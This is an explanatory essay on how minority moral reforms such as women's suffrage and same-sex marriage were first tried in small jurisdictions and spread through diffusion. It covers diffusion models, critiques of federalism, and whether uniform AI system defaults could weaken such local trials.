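# Local trials of minority moral positions, and whether uniform AI defaults would end them

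## What a local trial of a moral reform is

Several moral reforms that most people once rejected, including religious toleration, votes for women and same-sex marriage, became law first in one small or remote place and only later in the larger countries around it. One explanation is that having many separate lawmaking bodies let a minority try its idea somewhere, and outsiders then copied what they saw working. Critics answer that broad social change or orders from central governments were mostly responsible for these reforms, and that local independence has also protected many injustices. The dispute now matters in practice because people in many countries bring their questions and paperwork to the same few AI systems, which could behave the same way everywhere.

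| Reform | Pioneers | When the reform became general |
|---|---|---|
| Religious toleration | Rhode Island (settled 1636, royal charter 1663); Pennsylvania (1682) | United States: 1791 for the federal government, 1833 for the last state with an official church |
| Votes for women | Wyoming Territory (1869); New Zealand (1893) | United States: 1920; most of Europe by 1950; Switzerland: 1971 |
| Same-sex marriage | Netherlands (2001); Massachusetts (2004) | United States: 2015; most of Western Europe by 2017; not general worldwide |

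"First" needs a qualification in every row. Rhode Island was the first English colony in America to do without an official church and leave belief to the individual, but Transylvania (1568) and Poland (1573) had passed narrower toleration laws long before. Pennsylvania came 46 years after the first Rhode Island settlement and reserved public office for Christians, so it counts as a pioneer more for its size than its date. Wyoming was the first American territory or state to give women the vote on the same terms as men and keep it that way, though New Jersey had let some women with property vote until 1807. New Zealand, then a self-governing British colony, was the first country where women in general could vote for the national parliament, though they could not stand for it until 1919.

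According to Pew Research Center's *Key facts about same-sex marriage around the world* (2026), the Netherlands was the first country to open marriage to same-sex couples. The first weddings took place on 1 April 2001. Denmark had offered registered partnerships, a lesser status, since 1989. Ontario and British Columbia began marrying same-sex couples the year before Massachusetts became the first American state to do so.

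"General" is even less precise. After 1920, many Southern states kept Black women from voting, as they did Black men, for another four decades. Same-sex marriage is legal in the United States and much of Europe, but not in most of the world. Equaldex's *Same-sex marriage*, a database whose readers can report errors, lists 39 countries where it is legal and 108 places that ban it. Some counts give 38 because they leave out Nepal. Couples there could register provisionally from 2023, and Ellerton's *Nepal* (2026) reports that on 18 June 2026 the Supreme Court ordered the government to write marriage equality into law. Pew dates Nepal's change to 2024 and Equaldex dates it to 2026, so even for a reform this recent, the date depends on what counts as adoption.

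### The parts of a trial

A jurisdiction is a place with the power to make its own law on the issue, such as a country, state, province, Swiss canton, colony or territory. Jurisdictional diversity means that many such places exist and that their laws and majorities differ. Both conditions matter, because fifty states with identical electorates would have very few different laws to try.

A minority moral position is a view of right and wrong that most people in the wider society reject at the time. In 2001, when the first same-sex couples married in the Netherlands, Pew found that 35% of American adults favoured same-sex marriage and 57% opposed it. By 2023, 63% favoured it and 34% opposed it. In a local trial, one jurisdiction adopts a contested reform while the rest keep the old rule. The first place to adopt the reform is the pioneer, and places that adopt it later are followers.

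The word "trial" flatters the process a little. The people who pass such a law usually think it is right, and they aren't running an experiment. There is no control group and no end date. Still, the process has an order to it, and it breaks into four steps:

1. A local majority forms for a position that the wider society rejects.
2. Lawmakers change the law, and officials apply it.
3. News of the results travels to other places.
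4. Other jurisdictions adopt the reform.

Any of the four steps can fail while the others hold. In the first step, "majority" has to mean a majority of whoever decides. In Massachusetts that was four judges out of seven, and in Pennsylvania one very large landowner, William Penn, held the initiative. The second step requires both a statute and officials who apply it, because a law that clerks ignore has no results to observe. In Nepal, Ellerton writes, local authorities were often slow and inconsistent in carrying out the provisional order of 2023.

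The hardest part of the third step is deciding what counts as a result. In *Four Ways We Can Improve Policy Diffusion Research* (2016), the political scientist Fabrizio Gilardi distinguishes three kinds of success that lawmakers can look for elsewhere: whether a policy met its goals, how hard it was to carry out, and whether it kept its political support. The last two apply well enough to moral reforms, but the first is difficult to apply because supporters and opponents do not share a goal. A trial of women's suffrage can show that households carried on despite predictions of disaster, but not that women were entitled to vote. That result gives people who objected because they expected disaster a reason to change their minds, but it may give none to people who objected on principle.

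The fourth step is where a trial turns into a wider reform, and most of the argument is about why it happens.

### Diffusion and its four forms

Diffusion occurs when one jurisdiction's adoption of a reform changes the chance that another adopts it. Suppose place A has adopted a reform and place B has not. Let p₁ be the chance that B adopts it this year, and p₀ the chance that B would have adopted it this year if A never had, in otherwise identical circumstances. Diffusion means that p₁ and p₀ differ. Usually p₁ is larger, but it can be smaller, because a reform that goes badly in A can discourage B. Nobody observes both numbers for the same place in the same year, so researchers must estimate p₀ from a comparison or a model.

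Researchers commonly name four ways in which A's choice might affect B's. Blatter, Portmann and Rausis (2021), in *Theorizing policy diffusion*, call these "widely accepted" but consider the list patchy and propose to replace it. Gilardi counts three, leaving out coercion.

Learning happens when lawmakers adopt a policy because it has worked well elsewhere. In an example Gilardi takes from earlier work, American states tended to copy children's health insurance schemes from states that had covered more children while keeping costs low.

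In emulation, lawmakers copy a place they respect in order to resemble it, regardless of the policy's results. A small city might restrict smoking because a bigger city nearby has done so. *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion* (Shipan and Volden, 2008) calls this imitation and uses examples of children to distinguish it from learning. A child who avoids a stove after seeing someone burn a hand on it has learned from the result, while a child who jumps off the garage roof because an older brother did is only copying the brother.

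Governments compete for people or money. One may cut business taxes to keep firms from moving to a neighbour that has already cut them. Competition can also work against a reform, as when officials trim welfare payments because they fear attracting claimants from across the border.

Coercion means that a more powerful body forces or pays for the change. *The Global Diffusion of Public Policies*, a 2007 review, describes it in terms of threatened sanctions and promised aid. Shipan and Volden give a domestic example, in which American states raised the drinking age under the threat of losing federal highway money. A recent case in marriage law comes close. In August 2026, according to Watermark Out News' *Poland begins to legally recognize same-sex marriages from other countries* (2026), Polish registry offices began to record same-sex marriages from abroad, after the European Union's highest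 court had ruled for a couple who married in Germany. The month before, Poland's president had vetoed bills extending rights to same-sex couples. Poland still does not let such couples marry at home, so the court's pressure has led to recognition but not adoption.

These forms differ greatly in how much they depend on the pioneer's experience. Learning uses all four steps, because it requires results. Emulation requires only the news that a respected place has acted, and coercion can happen without a trial. Anyone who values local trials as a way to find out whether a moral reform is good is relying on learning. Evidence that a reform spread by prestige or by court order gives little support to this use of trials.

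Emulation may still matter a great deal for moral questions. Gilardi describes how the burden of proof shifts from the advocates of a radical idea to its opponents once enough places have accepted it. The first place to adopt a reform could start that shift before anyone has measured its effects.

Shipan and Volden tried to tell the forms apart in practice by studying anti-smoking rules in the 675 largest American cities between 1975 and 2000. They measured learning by how widely other cities in the same state had adopted a rule, imitation by whether the nearest bigger city had it, competition by the likely economic spillovers between nearby cities, and coercion by whether the state had passed its own law or barred cities from acting. They found evidence of all four. The effect of imitation faded sooner than the rest, and larger cities were better at learning and less prone to imitate.

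The study's weak point is its measure of learning. Success was hard to measure in each city, so Shipan and Volden counted opportunities to learn, reasoning that a rule many cities adopt and few repeal probably works. They could cite separate research showing that smoking restrictions work, but few moral reforms have comparable evidence. The count would also rise if opinion about smoking were shifting across the whole state at once, even if no city paid attention to any other.

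### When places change together without copying

That last possibility is a common cause, a condition that leads several jurisdictions to adopt the same reform without influencing one another. Rising education, falling church attendance or a long war could lead several legislatures to pass the same reform, just as rain leads people on a street to put up their umbrellas at about the same time. In the notation above, p₁ equals p₀, and both rise together.

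The two processes look alike from a distance. In both, one place acts first, a few follow and then many do. Both also produce geographic clusters, since neighbouring places tend to share an economy and a religion as well as a border. Gilardi warns that this clustering makes diffusion hard to separate from common pressures, and that loose theories make it easy to mistake independent decisions for influence. Geographic closeness is also poor evidence for any one kind of diffusion, because it can stand for several. Gilardi reports a survey of more than 100 diffusion studies in which it served as the measure of learning 10 times, of emulation 11 times and of competition 3 times.

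The dates in the table show that a reform began in one place and was later adopted in many, but they cannot show whether the later adopters learned from the pioneer or responded to a common cause. Better evidence of learning would be that followers studied the pioneer's results, or that adoption sped up after good news and slowed after bad. Both explanations can also be true. A common cause may make twenty legislatures ready to act, while one pioneer's example determines which of them acts this year.

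### What an AI default is

An AI default is what a system such as ChatGPT says, does or refuses when nobody has instructed it otherwise. People who type a request leave most things unsaid, such as how long or blunt the answer should be and whether it should mention the moral side of the matter. A phone's factory ringtone is also a default, and many people never change it.

Developers set these defaults partly through training and partly through written policy. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public statement of how its models should behave, contains fixed rules alongside defaults that users and developers can override. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes a comparable document called a constitution. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a default as the model's "best guess" when nobody has stated a preference. In its example, a user asks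 for help with a business plan for a tobacco company. The model should provide the plan, and demanding an ethical justification first would break the policy. OpenAI has therefore made a moral choice, at least about when a model should raise ethical objections, and that choice applies to every user who does not ask for something else.

OpenAI also says its models do not yet fully match the document. A published default therefore describes intended behavior, and testing is needed to find out what a system does.

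The voters of one province might come to believe that killing animals for food is wrong, while the rest of the country goes on eating meat.

- Opinions the system voices. A resident asks whether eating meat is wrong. The system might take a side, set out several views or decline to answer.
- Requests the system refuses. A campaigner wants help planning a blockade of a slaughterhouse. The system may help, help with part of it, or say no.
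- Rules the system applies when it runs a service. The school board uses an AI system to order canteen meals, and its instructions say nothing about gelatine. The system has to do something about gelatine.

OpenAI uses "default" only for behaviour that people can override. It uses "hard rules" for limits that users and developers cannot lift, such as the refusal to help make a bomb. The wider sense of "default" covers both, because the campaigner in the example meets a refusal either way.

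Running a service has received the least public explanation of the three. OpenAI's article covers it mainly in a remark on "agentic" settings, where a model takes actions as well as answering. In these settings, the company expects the model to fill in missing details while limiting side effects. Yet running a service looks the most like law, because the child in the canteen never sees the instructions and cannot change them.

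A uniform default is one that is the same in every jurisdiction. The technology doesn't require uniformity, since a developer can build a localised version with different defaults for one country or region. But if the same few systems, with the same settings, advised voters, helped campaigners and ran offices everywhere, it could become harder for a province to differ from other places, even if it kept its full legal powers.

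Whether that would be a loss depends partly on whether the example of places like Rhode Island, Wyoming and the Netherlands led others to adopt these reforms, or whether the others would have changed their laws at about the same time anyway. If example had little effect, uniform defaults would do little harm here. If it mattered a lot, the next question is whether AI systems that behave alike everywhere would stop reforms from spreading this way, and at which of the four steps.

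## The case for many jurisdictions: a national minority can be a local majority

An idea with 30% support across a country will lose a national vote. If the country lets each province decide, the idea needs a majority in only one province to become law there. Supporters of jurisdictional diversity think many moral reforms began this way, and their argument is older than most of those reforms.

### From personal experiments to state laboratories

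The English philosopher John Stuart Mill made the general argument in *On Liberty* (1859). He wrote that people are fallible and most of their truths are half-truths, so it is useful to have "different experiments of living" as well as different opinions. He wanted people to find out in practice what a way of life was worth.

Mill was writing about individuals, and his argument is harder to apply to provinces. He limited the freedom to experiment to conduct "short of injury to others", and someone who takes up an unusual way of life bears most of the results personally. But a law binds everyone in the jurisdiction, including the people who voted against it. Mill's argument applies most easily to laws that lift a restriction, such as those allowing religious toleration or same-sex marriage, because they let some people try something without requiring it of their neighbours. It gives much weaker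 support to a provincial ban on meat.

The version for governments comes from Justice Louis Brandeis's dissent in *New State Ice Co. v. Liebmann* (1932). Oklahoma required a licence from anyone who wanted to sell ice, and the Supreme Court struck the law down. Brandeis thought judges should be very slow to stop a state from trying something new, and wrote that "a single courageous State may, if its citizens choose, serve as a laboratory" without risk to the rest of the country.

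Lawyers have since applied that argument well beyond the ice business. Cai and Treisman (2007), in *Political decentralization and policy experimentation*, note that people have used it to defend state control over physician-assisted suicide and medical marijuana. They also challenge Brandeis by pointing out that a central government can run different policies in different regions without giving up any power. That seems right for something like a job-training scheme, but it helps much less with a minority moral position, because the national government would have to want to try an idea that most of the country rejects.

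In *Dissenting by deciding* (2005), the law professor Heather Gerken argues that the usual account gives dissenters two options. They can bargain with the majority and share in governing, but get only a diluted version of what they want. Or they can state their full view in a protest or a minority report, without governing anything. They have a third option when a country splits its decisions among many bodies. People who are outnumbered nationally may be a majority on a school board, on a jury or in a state, where they can enact their view and create what Gerken calls "a real-life instantiation of their views".

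Her main example is San Francisco, which married same-sex couples for several weeks until a court stopped it. In Harvard Law School's interview *Professor Heather Gerken says it can*, she said the weddings gave people "a concrete practice, not just an abstract issue, to debate". They did, but San Francisco makes a poor local trial. California law governed marriage and the city had no power to change it, so the weddings ended before anyone could see their effects.

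Gerken doesn't claim that local majorities are right. Another of her examples is a school board that makes teachers teach creationism, and harmful local laws can start the same way. She also accepts that acting on a minority view may cause a backlash, and that the wider majority can often overrule the local decision or take back the power to make it.

Charles, in *Dissent, Diversity, and Democracy* (2013), objects that people who run a government have stopped being dissenters, since "they are the state" and carry its burdens. He is probably right that "dissenters" is the wrong word, but those burdens are much of what makes a trial informative. A government that adopts a protest movement's idea has to settle details the movement could leave vague. It has to issue licences, resolve disputes and answer for whatever goes wrong, and outsiders can watch it do so.

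### How often a minority wins somewhere

How much it helps to split up the vote depends on how unevenly the country's supporters are spread. Take fifty jurisdictions of equal population, where average support for a reform is 30%. Suppose that support across them follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. About two-thirds of the places then have support between 20% and 40%. A majority requires 50%, which is 20 points, or two standard deviations, above the average. The chance that any given place gets there is:

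P(support above 50%) = 1 − Φ((50 − 30) / 10) = 1 − Φ(2) ≈ 0.0228

Here Φ(2) is the share of a bell curve that lies below two standard deviations above its average. Multiplying 0.0228 by fifty gives the expected number of local majorities, about 1.1. If the places are independent of one another, the chance that at least one has a majority is:

1 − (1 − 0.0228)⁵⁰ ≈ 0.68

The same steps with a narrower and a wider spread give very different answers.

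| Standard deviation | Chance of a majority in any one place | Expected number of majorities | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 0.003% | 0.0016 | 0.16% |
| 10 points | 2.3% | 1.1 | 68% |
| 15 points | 9.1% | 4.6 | 99% |

Average support is 30% in every row, so a national vote would always fail. Halving the spread from 10 points to 5 makes a pioneer more than 400 times less likely, because a majority is then four standard deviations above the average. National polls alone would show no difference between the two countries.

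Of the calculation's large assumptions, independence is the least realistic. Neighbouring provinces share churches, newspapers and employers, so their opinions tend to be similar. Suppose the fifty places come in ten blocs of five, with identical opinion inside each bloc. Each place still has a 2.3% chance of a local majority, and the expected number of majorities is still 1.1. But the chance of at least one falls from 68% to about 21%, because majorities now occur only in groups of five. If all fifty places shared one opinion, it would fall to 2.3%.

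Opinion can also shift everywhere at once. If average support rose to 40% and the spread stayed at 10 points, the expected number of local majorities would increase to about eight, and at least one would be nearly certain, but the national vote would still fail. So when opinion shifts slowly across a whole country, local majorities can appear long before a national one, whether or not places influence each other.

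The bell curve is also a doubtful assumption, because the answer depends entirely on its far edge, where real places are least likely to follow it. The economist Charles Tiebout suggested in 1956 that people move to places whose policies suit them, and such sorting would widen the spread. On a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 points, a place with 60% support would be six standard deviations above the mean and close to impossible, but a few shiploads of like-minded settlers could produce one.

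### Why the margins go first

The calculation also assumes that a reform needs the support of half the population. John Morris, who lived in the mining town of South Pass City, Wyoming, had a less demanding theory, that great reforms begin where "opposition is weakest" rather than where people need them most, and spread from there. He wrote this in a letter to *The Revolution*, a national women's rights magazine. The letter described a visit he and his wife Esther made in December 1869, just after Wyoming Territory gave women the vote, to congratulate William Bright, the saloonkeeper and legislator who had introduced the bill.

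*Right Choice, Wrong Reasons*, a history of the Wyoming vote, reports that by Morris's own account the couple were among very few people in South Pass City who approved of the new law. The bill passed six votes to two in one chamber and seven to four in the other, so thirteen men and a governor willing to sign were enough. If 30% of a place supports a reform, 20% opposes it and the other half doesn't much care, the supporters can win without coming close to a majority of the public. Weak opposition may therefore be much more common than the table suggests, especially in places with small legislatures and few settled habits.

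The sociologist John Markoff (1999), in *Where and When Was Democracy Invented?*, found a similar pattern on a larger scale. He looked for the first places to adopt, from the 1780s onwards, the institutions now considered democratic, and concluded that the great innovations generally did not begin in the world's centres of wealth and power. In his account, women's suffrage spread from marginal places towards powerful ones. The first large territory in Europe to give women the vote was Finland in 1906, then still part of the Russian Empire, followed by Norway and Denmark. In Latin America, Ecuador was first, in 1929, ahead of richer countries with closer ties to Europe.

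The secret ballot is Markoff's best-documented case of a practice that spread. Many eighteenth-century democrats considered public voting the honest method. Markoff dates the first effective and uniform use of the secret ballot to 1856, in the British colonies of Victoria and South Australia. Britain adopted it in 1872 and Belgium in 1877, and American states began to follow in 1888. French law had required secrecy since 1848, but Markoff counts it as effective only from 1913, when voting booths became compulsory. People debating the reform in England, the United States and Latin America called it the "Australian ballot", so they evidently knew its origin. That is better evidence of influence than the order of the dates, though it doesn't distinguish learning from emulation.

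To explain why Victoria came first, Markoff points out that the colony was new and had little electoral tradition and a lot of social turbulence. British workers in its towns and gold fields had also brought the programme of the Chartists, a movement for working-class voting rights that had demanded the secret ballot in Britain. The idea came from the centre of the empire but was first put into practice at its edge, which fits Morris's theory well. Reformers in Victoria had much less in their way than those in London, who faced an established way of voting and a class of people who benefited from it.

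Chance also explains at least part of Markoff's pattern, because there are many more marginal places than great powers. If a hundred places were equally likely to go first and five were great powers, a smaller place would go first 95% of the time. Markoff also names big exceptions, including the French armies that carried new institutions across Europe in the 1790s. And a place that is early on one question can be very late on another. In 1848 Switzerland became the first country in Europe to drop property qualifications for voting nationally, but it was among the last to let women vote.

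None of this weakens the case for local trials much. The case requires only that small places sometimes go first and that people in larger places notice, not that small places be wiser or more inventive. Markoff (2024), in *Geographic Tunnel Vision and the Past and Future of Democracy*, still thinks people looking for ways to improve democracy should search well beyond the familiar Western examples.

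### Why a trial can persuade when argument has failed

Some opponents of the secret ballot feared bad results, and others disliked it on principle. According to Markoff, some critics thought written ballots would make it easier to falsify the count. Montesquieu, the eighteenth-century French political philosopher, believed that secret voting had ruined the Roman republic because the elite could no longer guide the common people. A leading opponent of the Australian law called it "not only unconstitutional, but un-English".

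The complaint about fraud is a prediction, and once two colonies had voted in secret for a few years, anyone could check it against their counts. Montesquieu's objection is also a prediction, though it would take longer to check. Election results could not show whether secrecy was un-English.

Predictions like these are hard to answer by argument because the people arguing have already picked a side. A campaigner will say a reform is harmless whether or not it is, so an opponent learns very little from hearing it. The opponent learns more if another jurisdiction adopts the reform and a decade passes without the predicted harm, because that would be much less likely if the prediction were true.

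Some made-up numbers show how large the effect can be. An opponent is 80% sure that a reform will cause serious harm. She thinks that if she is right, there is a 10% chance that a ten-year trial would pass without visible trouble, perhaps because the harm is slow. If she is wrong, she puts that chance at 90%, allowing for troubles that would have come anyway. The ten years pass quietly. Her confidence should now be:

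(0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9) ≈ 0.31

After one trial, she has gone from fairly sure that she was right to fairly sure that she was wrong. If the trial had gone visibly badly, the same reasoning would have raised her confidence from 80% to 97%, and reasonable supporters would have had to take the result seriously.

The example is generous in assuming that she regards the pioneer as a fair test. If she thinks the place is so unusual that a quiet decade there would be just as likely either way, the two chances are equal and her view shouldn't change. She may also distrust the reports, particularly if they come from officials who passed the law. And harm to children or to public morals could take a generation to appear, so a determined opponent could keep waiting for a long time.

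### Waiting for somebody else to go first

Economists have their own objection to Brandeis. If a trial is risky and everyone can see the results, it is sensible for each place to free-ride by letting another place take the risk. Susan Rose-Ackerman (1980), in *Risk Taking and Reelection*, applied this idea to politicians who want to keep their jobs, and showed that free-riding weakens their reasons to try anything new. A governor whose experiment fails may lose the next election, while governors elsewhere can copy a success without taking the risk.

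Callander and Harstad (2013), in *Experimentation in Federal Systems*, later published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* (2015), worked the problem out for two districts that want somewhat different policies. Their model has three stages:

1. Each district picks a policy, which may or may not be the one it likes best.
2. Each decides whether to experiment with it. An experiment costs k and succeeds with probability p, and success makes the policy worth 1 more.
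3. Both see the results. Each then keeps its own policy or switches to the other's, and it pays a penalty if the policy it ends up with doesn't suit it.

Suppose p is 0.5 and k is 0.4. A district on its own would experiment, since it expects to gain 0.5 at a cost of 0.4. But if an identical neighbour is already experimenting, the district gains from its own experiment only if it succeeds and the neighbour's fails. If the neighbour's succeeds, the district can copy it, and if both fail, the district gains nothing. The chance that only the district's experiment succeeds is p(1 − p), or 0.25, so its expected gain is less than the cost and it waits. Yet the second experiment would be worthwhile for the two districts together, because both could use a success, which makes their combined expected gain from it 0.5.

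Differences between the districts weaken the temptation to copy, because the neighbour's policy fits less well and a home-grown success is worth more. With these numbers, both districts experiment once the penalty for living under the other's favourite policy reaches 0.6. When the districts are a little more alike than that, each deliberately picks a policy its neighbour will dislike, even though that policy suits it somewhat less well too, to discourage the neighbour from copying. "We just don't care that much about each other," Callander told Andrews (2015), who wrote about the research for Stanford's business school.

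Callander and Harstad point out that a state's experiment may bring no benefit to the rest of the country. They say Brandeis ignored this possibility, though he may have been right that the experiment carries no risk for other states. Their remedy is a central government that later imposes one policy on everyone, which gives each district a reason to experiment early in the hope that the centre will pick its policy. Callander's example is President Obama's national health insurance reform, which took up elements of an earlier Massachusetts law.

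For moral reforms, the objection is weaker than it seems. Even in the model, free-riding doesn't stop all experiments, because when the two districts are nearly identical, one goes ahead and the other waits. That is wasteful if the aim is to find the best health policy, but a local trial of a moral reform needs only one district.

The people who push for a moral reform also have different motives from the districts in the model. A district in the model experiments only to get a better policy, so it has reason to wait if it can copy one from a neighbouring district. People who think those around them are suffering an injustice don't have that reason, because waiting prolongs the injustice. Other pioneers want something that only an early mover can get. Some of Wyoming's legislators, for instance, hoped that giving women the vote would bring the territory publicity and settlers, and the fortieth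 place to pass such a law would not have got that publicity.

Local reasons like these determine which reforms get a trial, and they don't favour the most important ones. A province that depends on cattle is among the least likely to ban slaughterhouses, although a ban would change more there than anywhere else. Local reasons also make the results easier to dismiss. In the numerical example, once the penalty for a poor fit rises above 1, neither district would copy the other's success, because the policy would do it more harm than good. Wyoming had about six adult men for every adult woman in 1869, so a member of Parliament in London could reasonably have doubted that events there were much of a guide to Britain.

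## The case against: common causes, and local power that protects injustice

People who doubt the value of local trials make two separate objections. The first is that the pioneer's example had little effect, because later adopters had their own reasons and would have acted anyway. The second is that local independence does great harm, because the people who most want the rest of the country to leave them alone are often oppressing somebody. Either objection could be right without the other. If the second is right, making every place behave alike might be an improvement.

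### How places can act in turn without copying

Several places can adopt the same reform over a few decades without influencing one another. In *A Formal Model of Learning and Policy Diffusion*, Volden, Ting and Carpenter (2008) showed that governments learning only from their own experience could have produced much of what researchers had accepted as evidence of diffusion. Craig Volden was criticising his own field, since he also co-wrote the study of city smoking rules published that year.

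Wikisum's *Volden, Ting, and Carpenter*, an unsigned set of graduate students' notes, sets out the model in plain terms:

1. A government has an old policy and could switch to a new one. It knows how well each fits its ideology. It also knows how well the old policy works, but not how well the new one would.
2. In the first period, it keeps the old policy or tries the new one.
3. If it tries the new one, it finds out how well it works. In the second period, it keeps the new policy or goes back.

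Volden and his co-authors solved this twice, once for governments that see only their own results and once for governments that also see each other's.

A simplified example shows how the isolated version can look like diffusion. Suppose the new policy is equally likely to work 3 points better than the old one or 3 points worse. A government that dislikes it on principle also pays a cost of c points in each period the policy is in force. In the first period the good and bad chances cancel out, so trying the policy costs c on average. In the second, the government keeps it only if it worked, which gives a one-in-two chance of gaining 3 − c. Trying is worthwhile if:

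−c + ½(3 − c) > 0, which means c < 1

Now suppose three provinces have costs of 1.4, 2.4 and 3.4, and rising education lowers each cost by 1 point a decade. Each province decides by its own current cost. After one decade, the first province's cost has fallen to 0.4, so it tries the policy. The second tries it after two decades and the third after three. On a timeline, this looks like a pioneer with two followers, even though no province influenced another.

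| What the provinces can see | If the policy works | If the policy fails |
|---|---|---|
| Only their own results | They adopt it one at a time, a decade apart | Each tries it and repeals it, a decade apart |
| Each other's results | The first adopts it and the other two follow at once | The first tries it and repeals it, and the other two stay out |

The second row differs because a province that has seen the policy succeed no longer has to guess whether it will work. It will adopt the policy if its cost is below 3. By then the other two provinces have costs of 1.4 and 2.4, so both adopt.

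With fifty provinces instead of three, the isolated version looks even more like diffusion. Clouser McCann notes in *Innovation Choices and Diffusion Patterns* (2014) that independent governments can produce an S-shaped curve of adoptions, slow at first, then fast, then slow again, as well as the familiar clusters of neighbouring adopters.

Adam (2016), in *Simulating policy diffusion through learning*, reached a similar conclusion with a computer simulation of 49 states on a square grid. In one version, the states learned only from their own experience, and in the other they relied mainly on their neighbours'. Adam concluded that clusters of states with the same policy could lead a researcher to see diffusion where there was none, and that reversals were a more reliable sign. States that learned from their neighbours were more likely to adopt a policy and later drop it without a change of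 government. However, Adam had given neighbours' results extra weight, which may account for some of the reversals. Governments also seldom take back a right once people are using it, so reversals are likely to be a less useful sign for moral reforms.

None of this proves that pioneers had no influence. Volden and his co-authors wrote only that systematic evidence of governments learning from one another "has been limited", and Gilardi (2010) thought even that assessment might be too pessimistic.

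The model also assumes that governments agree on what counts as a policy working, which they often don't on moral questions. Governments with strong enough views choose by ideology whatever the results. Only those in the middle would learn from the results, and there may be few of them.

### What might move many places at once

In the example, rising education was the only cause. Sociologists and political scientists have more developed explanations for why many governments might make the same change.

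In their theory of world society, the sociologist John Meyer and his colleagues argue that governments share a model of what a proper nation-state has, such as mass schooling, a constitution and rights for its citizens. A government adopts these things because proper states are supposed to have them, even if they don't fit its circumstances. This would explain why countries with very little in common have such similar institutions.

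It would also explain why the institutions often exist mainly on paper, a pattern Meyer and Brian Rowan called decoupling. Gilardi and Wasserfallen (2017), in *Policy Diffusion*, give the example of Ghana, which adopted a very loose form of inflation targeting, a respected monetary policy. The target for 2009 was 7 to 9%, but prices rose by more than 19%. A country could likewise give women the vote to look modern, without any interest in how the vote had worked out in New Zealand.

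World society theory explains why the fortieth country adopts a reform better than why the first does, because the first departs from the shared model. The theory also leaves open how a reform enters the model. If the reform would have entered without any pioneer, the model is a common cause. But if governments came to see votes for women as normal partly because New Zealand and Finland had them, the pioneers mattered a great deal, as examples to emulate rather than as tests.

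The electoral account, which has less to do with ideals, holds that politicians give the vote to people they expect to vote for them, and protect groups whose votes they want. Suppose a governing party has the support of 48% of 100,000 voters and will probably lose the next election. It could let another 100,000 people vote, and it thinks 55% of them would support it. That would give it 103,000 votes out of 200,000, or 51.5%. If it expected only 45% of the new voters to support it, its expected share would fall to 46.5%, and it would have good reason to oppose the reform.

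The party can make this calculation without a foreign example. Several parties in similar trouble could make it in the same decade, and the reform would seem to spread. But each party has to guess how people who have never voted will vote, and the best evidence would come from a place where similar people already vote. A local trial could therefore be very useful even to politicians who don't care whether the reform is just.

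### Freedom for whom

The second complaint, like Gerken's argument for local power, starts from the fact that people who are outnumbered nationally can be a majority somewhere. But a local majority has power over a local minority, and may want local control so that outsiders can't interfere.

The political scientist William Riker made this case in *Federalism* (1964), a book about countries that divide final authority between central and regional governments. Magazinnik (2020) outlines his argument in *Introduction to the American Political Process*. Riker argued that federalism is neither necessary for freedom, since Britain was free under a centralised government, nor sufficient for it, since Brazil was federal under the dictatorship of Getúlio Vargas. He also argued that federalism does not protect the national majority's freedom, because local opposition can block what that majority wants,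 as happened with civil rights in the United States. Free speech already gives minorities a chance to make policy by persuading others, but federalism gives some of them the right to make it without persuading anyone outside their region. Local trials of moral reforms depend on that right, as did slavery in the American South.

Riker also gave a condition for when this extra protection makes sense:

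U + D + E ≤ 0

U is the gain from one rule everywhere, which makes the law easier to follow, helps trade and deals with effects that cross borders. D and E are losses, written as negative numbers. D is the loss from making the decision centrally, which is high when many groups want different things, and E is the loss from enforcing it on a minority attached to its way of life. Local control makes sense when the losses are at least as large as the gain.

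Taken alone, this is a worrying way to decide moral questions. Slaveholders were so attached to slavery that they fought a war for it, which makes E enormous and strengthens the case for leaving them alone. The sum leaves out the suffering of the people they enslaved. Riker also suggested asking which minority benefits and what comes of it, and by that standard American federalism did very badly. Southern whites used states' rights to defend slavery and later segregation. It took a constitutional amendment in 1865 to abolish slavery, and federal laws and courts to break up segregation.

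In his article *Laboratories of Democratic Backsliding* and his book *Laboratories against Democracy*, Grumbach (2022) extends the complaint to what the states have done more recently. He notes in the article that many scholars do not count the United States as a democracy before the federal government began enforcing the Voting Rights Act of 1965 against the states.

Grumbach built a State Democracy Index from 51 indicators for each year from 2000 to 2018. The indicators include waiting times at polling places, registration rules, bans on voting by people with felony convictions, and how far district boundaries favour one party. A statistical model combined them into one score per state, giving more weight to indicators that tracked the others closely. He got very similar results when he weighted every indicator equally.

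He then compared changes in states that came under full Republican control with changes in other states over the same years. Republican control lowered a state's score by 0.44 to 0.48 standard deviations. North Carolina was among the most democratic states in 2000 and close to the bottom by 2018. That year, Republicans there won about 50.3% of the two-party vote and 10 of the state's 13 U.S. House seats. The electoral account gets a little support, because close competition between the parties was associated with scores 0.14 to 0.21 standard deviations higher, though not reliably.

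These findings cover election rules in one country, and new district boundaries and voting laws after the 2010 elections account for much of the effect. *Laboratories of Democratic Backsliding* doesn't compare local with central control. The federal government's record is also mixed. The Fugitive Slave Act of 1850, a federal law, required free states to help return people who had escaped from slavery. In 2013 the Supreme Court struck down important parts of the Voting Rights Act, which let states make some of the changes that worry Grumbach.

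Grumbach attributes the decline to the national Republican coalition; changes in a state's racial make-up explained little of it. In *Is democracy declining in the American states?* (Grossmann 2022), he told the political scientist Matt Grossmann that many of federalism's supposed advantages may well have been real in the past, but that national parties now interfere with them. If he is right, the states still have their separate powers but have lost much of the independence that made those powers useful for trying things out. His work is therefore a weaker argument against local trials than the title of his book suggests.

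### The reply: the centre often acts last

Defenders of local trials can point out that central governments rarely invent the reforms they impose. Vermont and Pennsylvania had begun to end slavery by 1780, but the Thirteenth Amendment did not abolish it nationally until 1865. Some states had old-age insurance before the federal government set up Social Security in 1935, and women could vote in many states before they could vote nationwide. On this view, Riker credits central government with reforms that had already survived a local trial.

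The dates are right, but Volden and his co-authors showed that this sort of evidence is weak. Grumbach told Grossmann that the state-by-state story of women's suffrage is plausible, but that the data to test it properly are lacking.

Even if reforms do start locally and spread, that does little to help people in the places that refuse to follow. The 1790 census counted about 700,000 enslaved people in the United States. The 1860 census counted nearly 4 million, after Southern legislators had eight decades to see that Pennsylvania managed without slavery. The reply is convincing about where reforms come from, but it doesn't answer Riker's complaint about the last places to change. A country could need local freedom to start reforms and central force to bring them to the places that resist, and it would be hard to know in advance when to switch from one to the other.

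### Learning what wins elections

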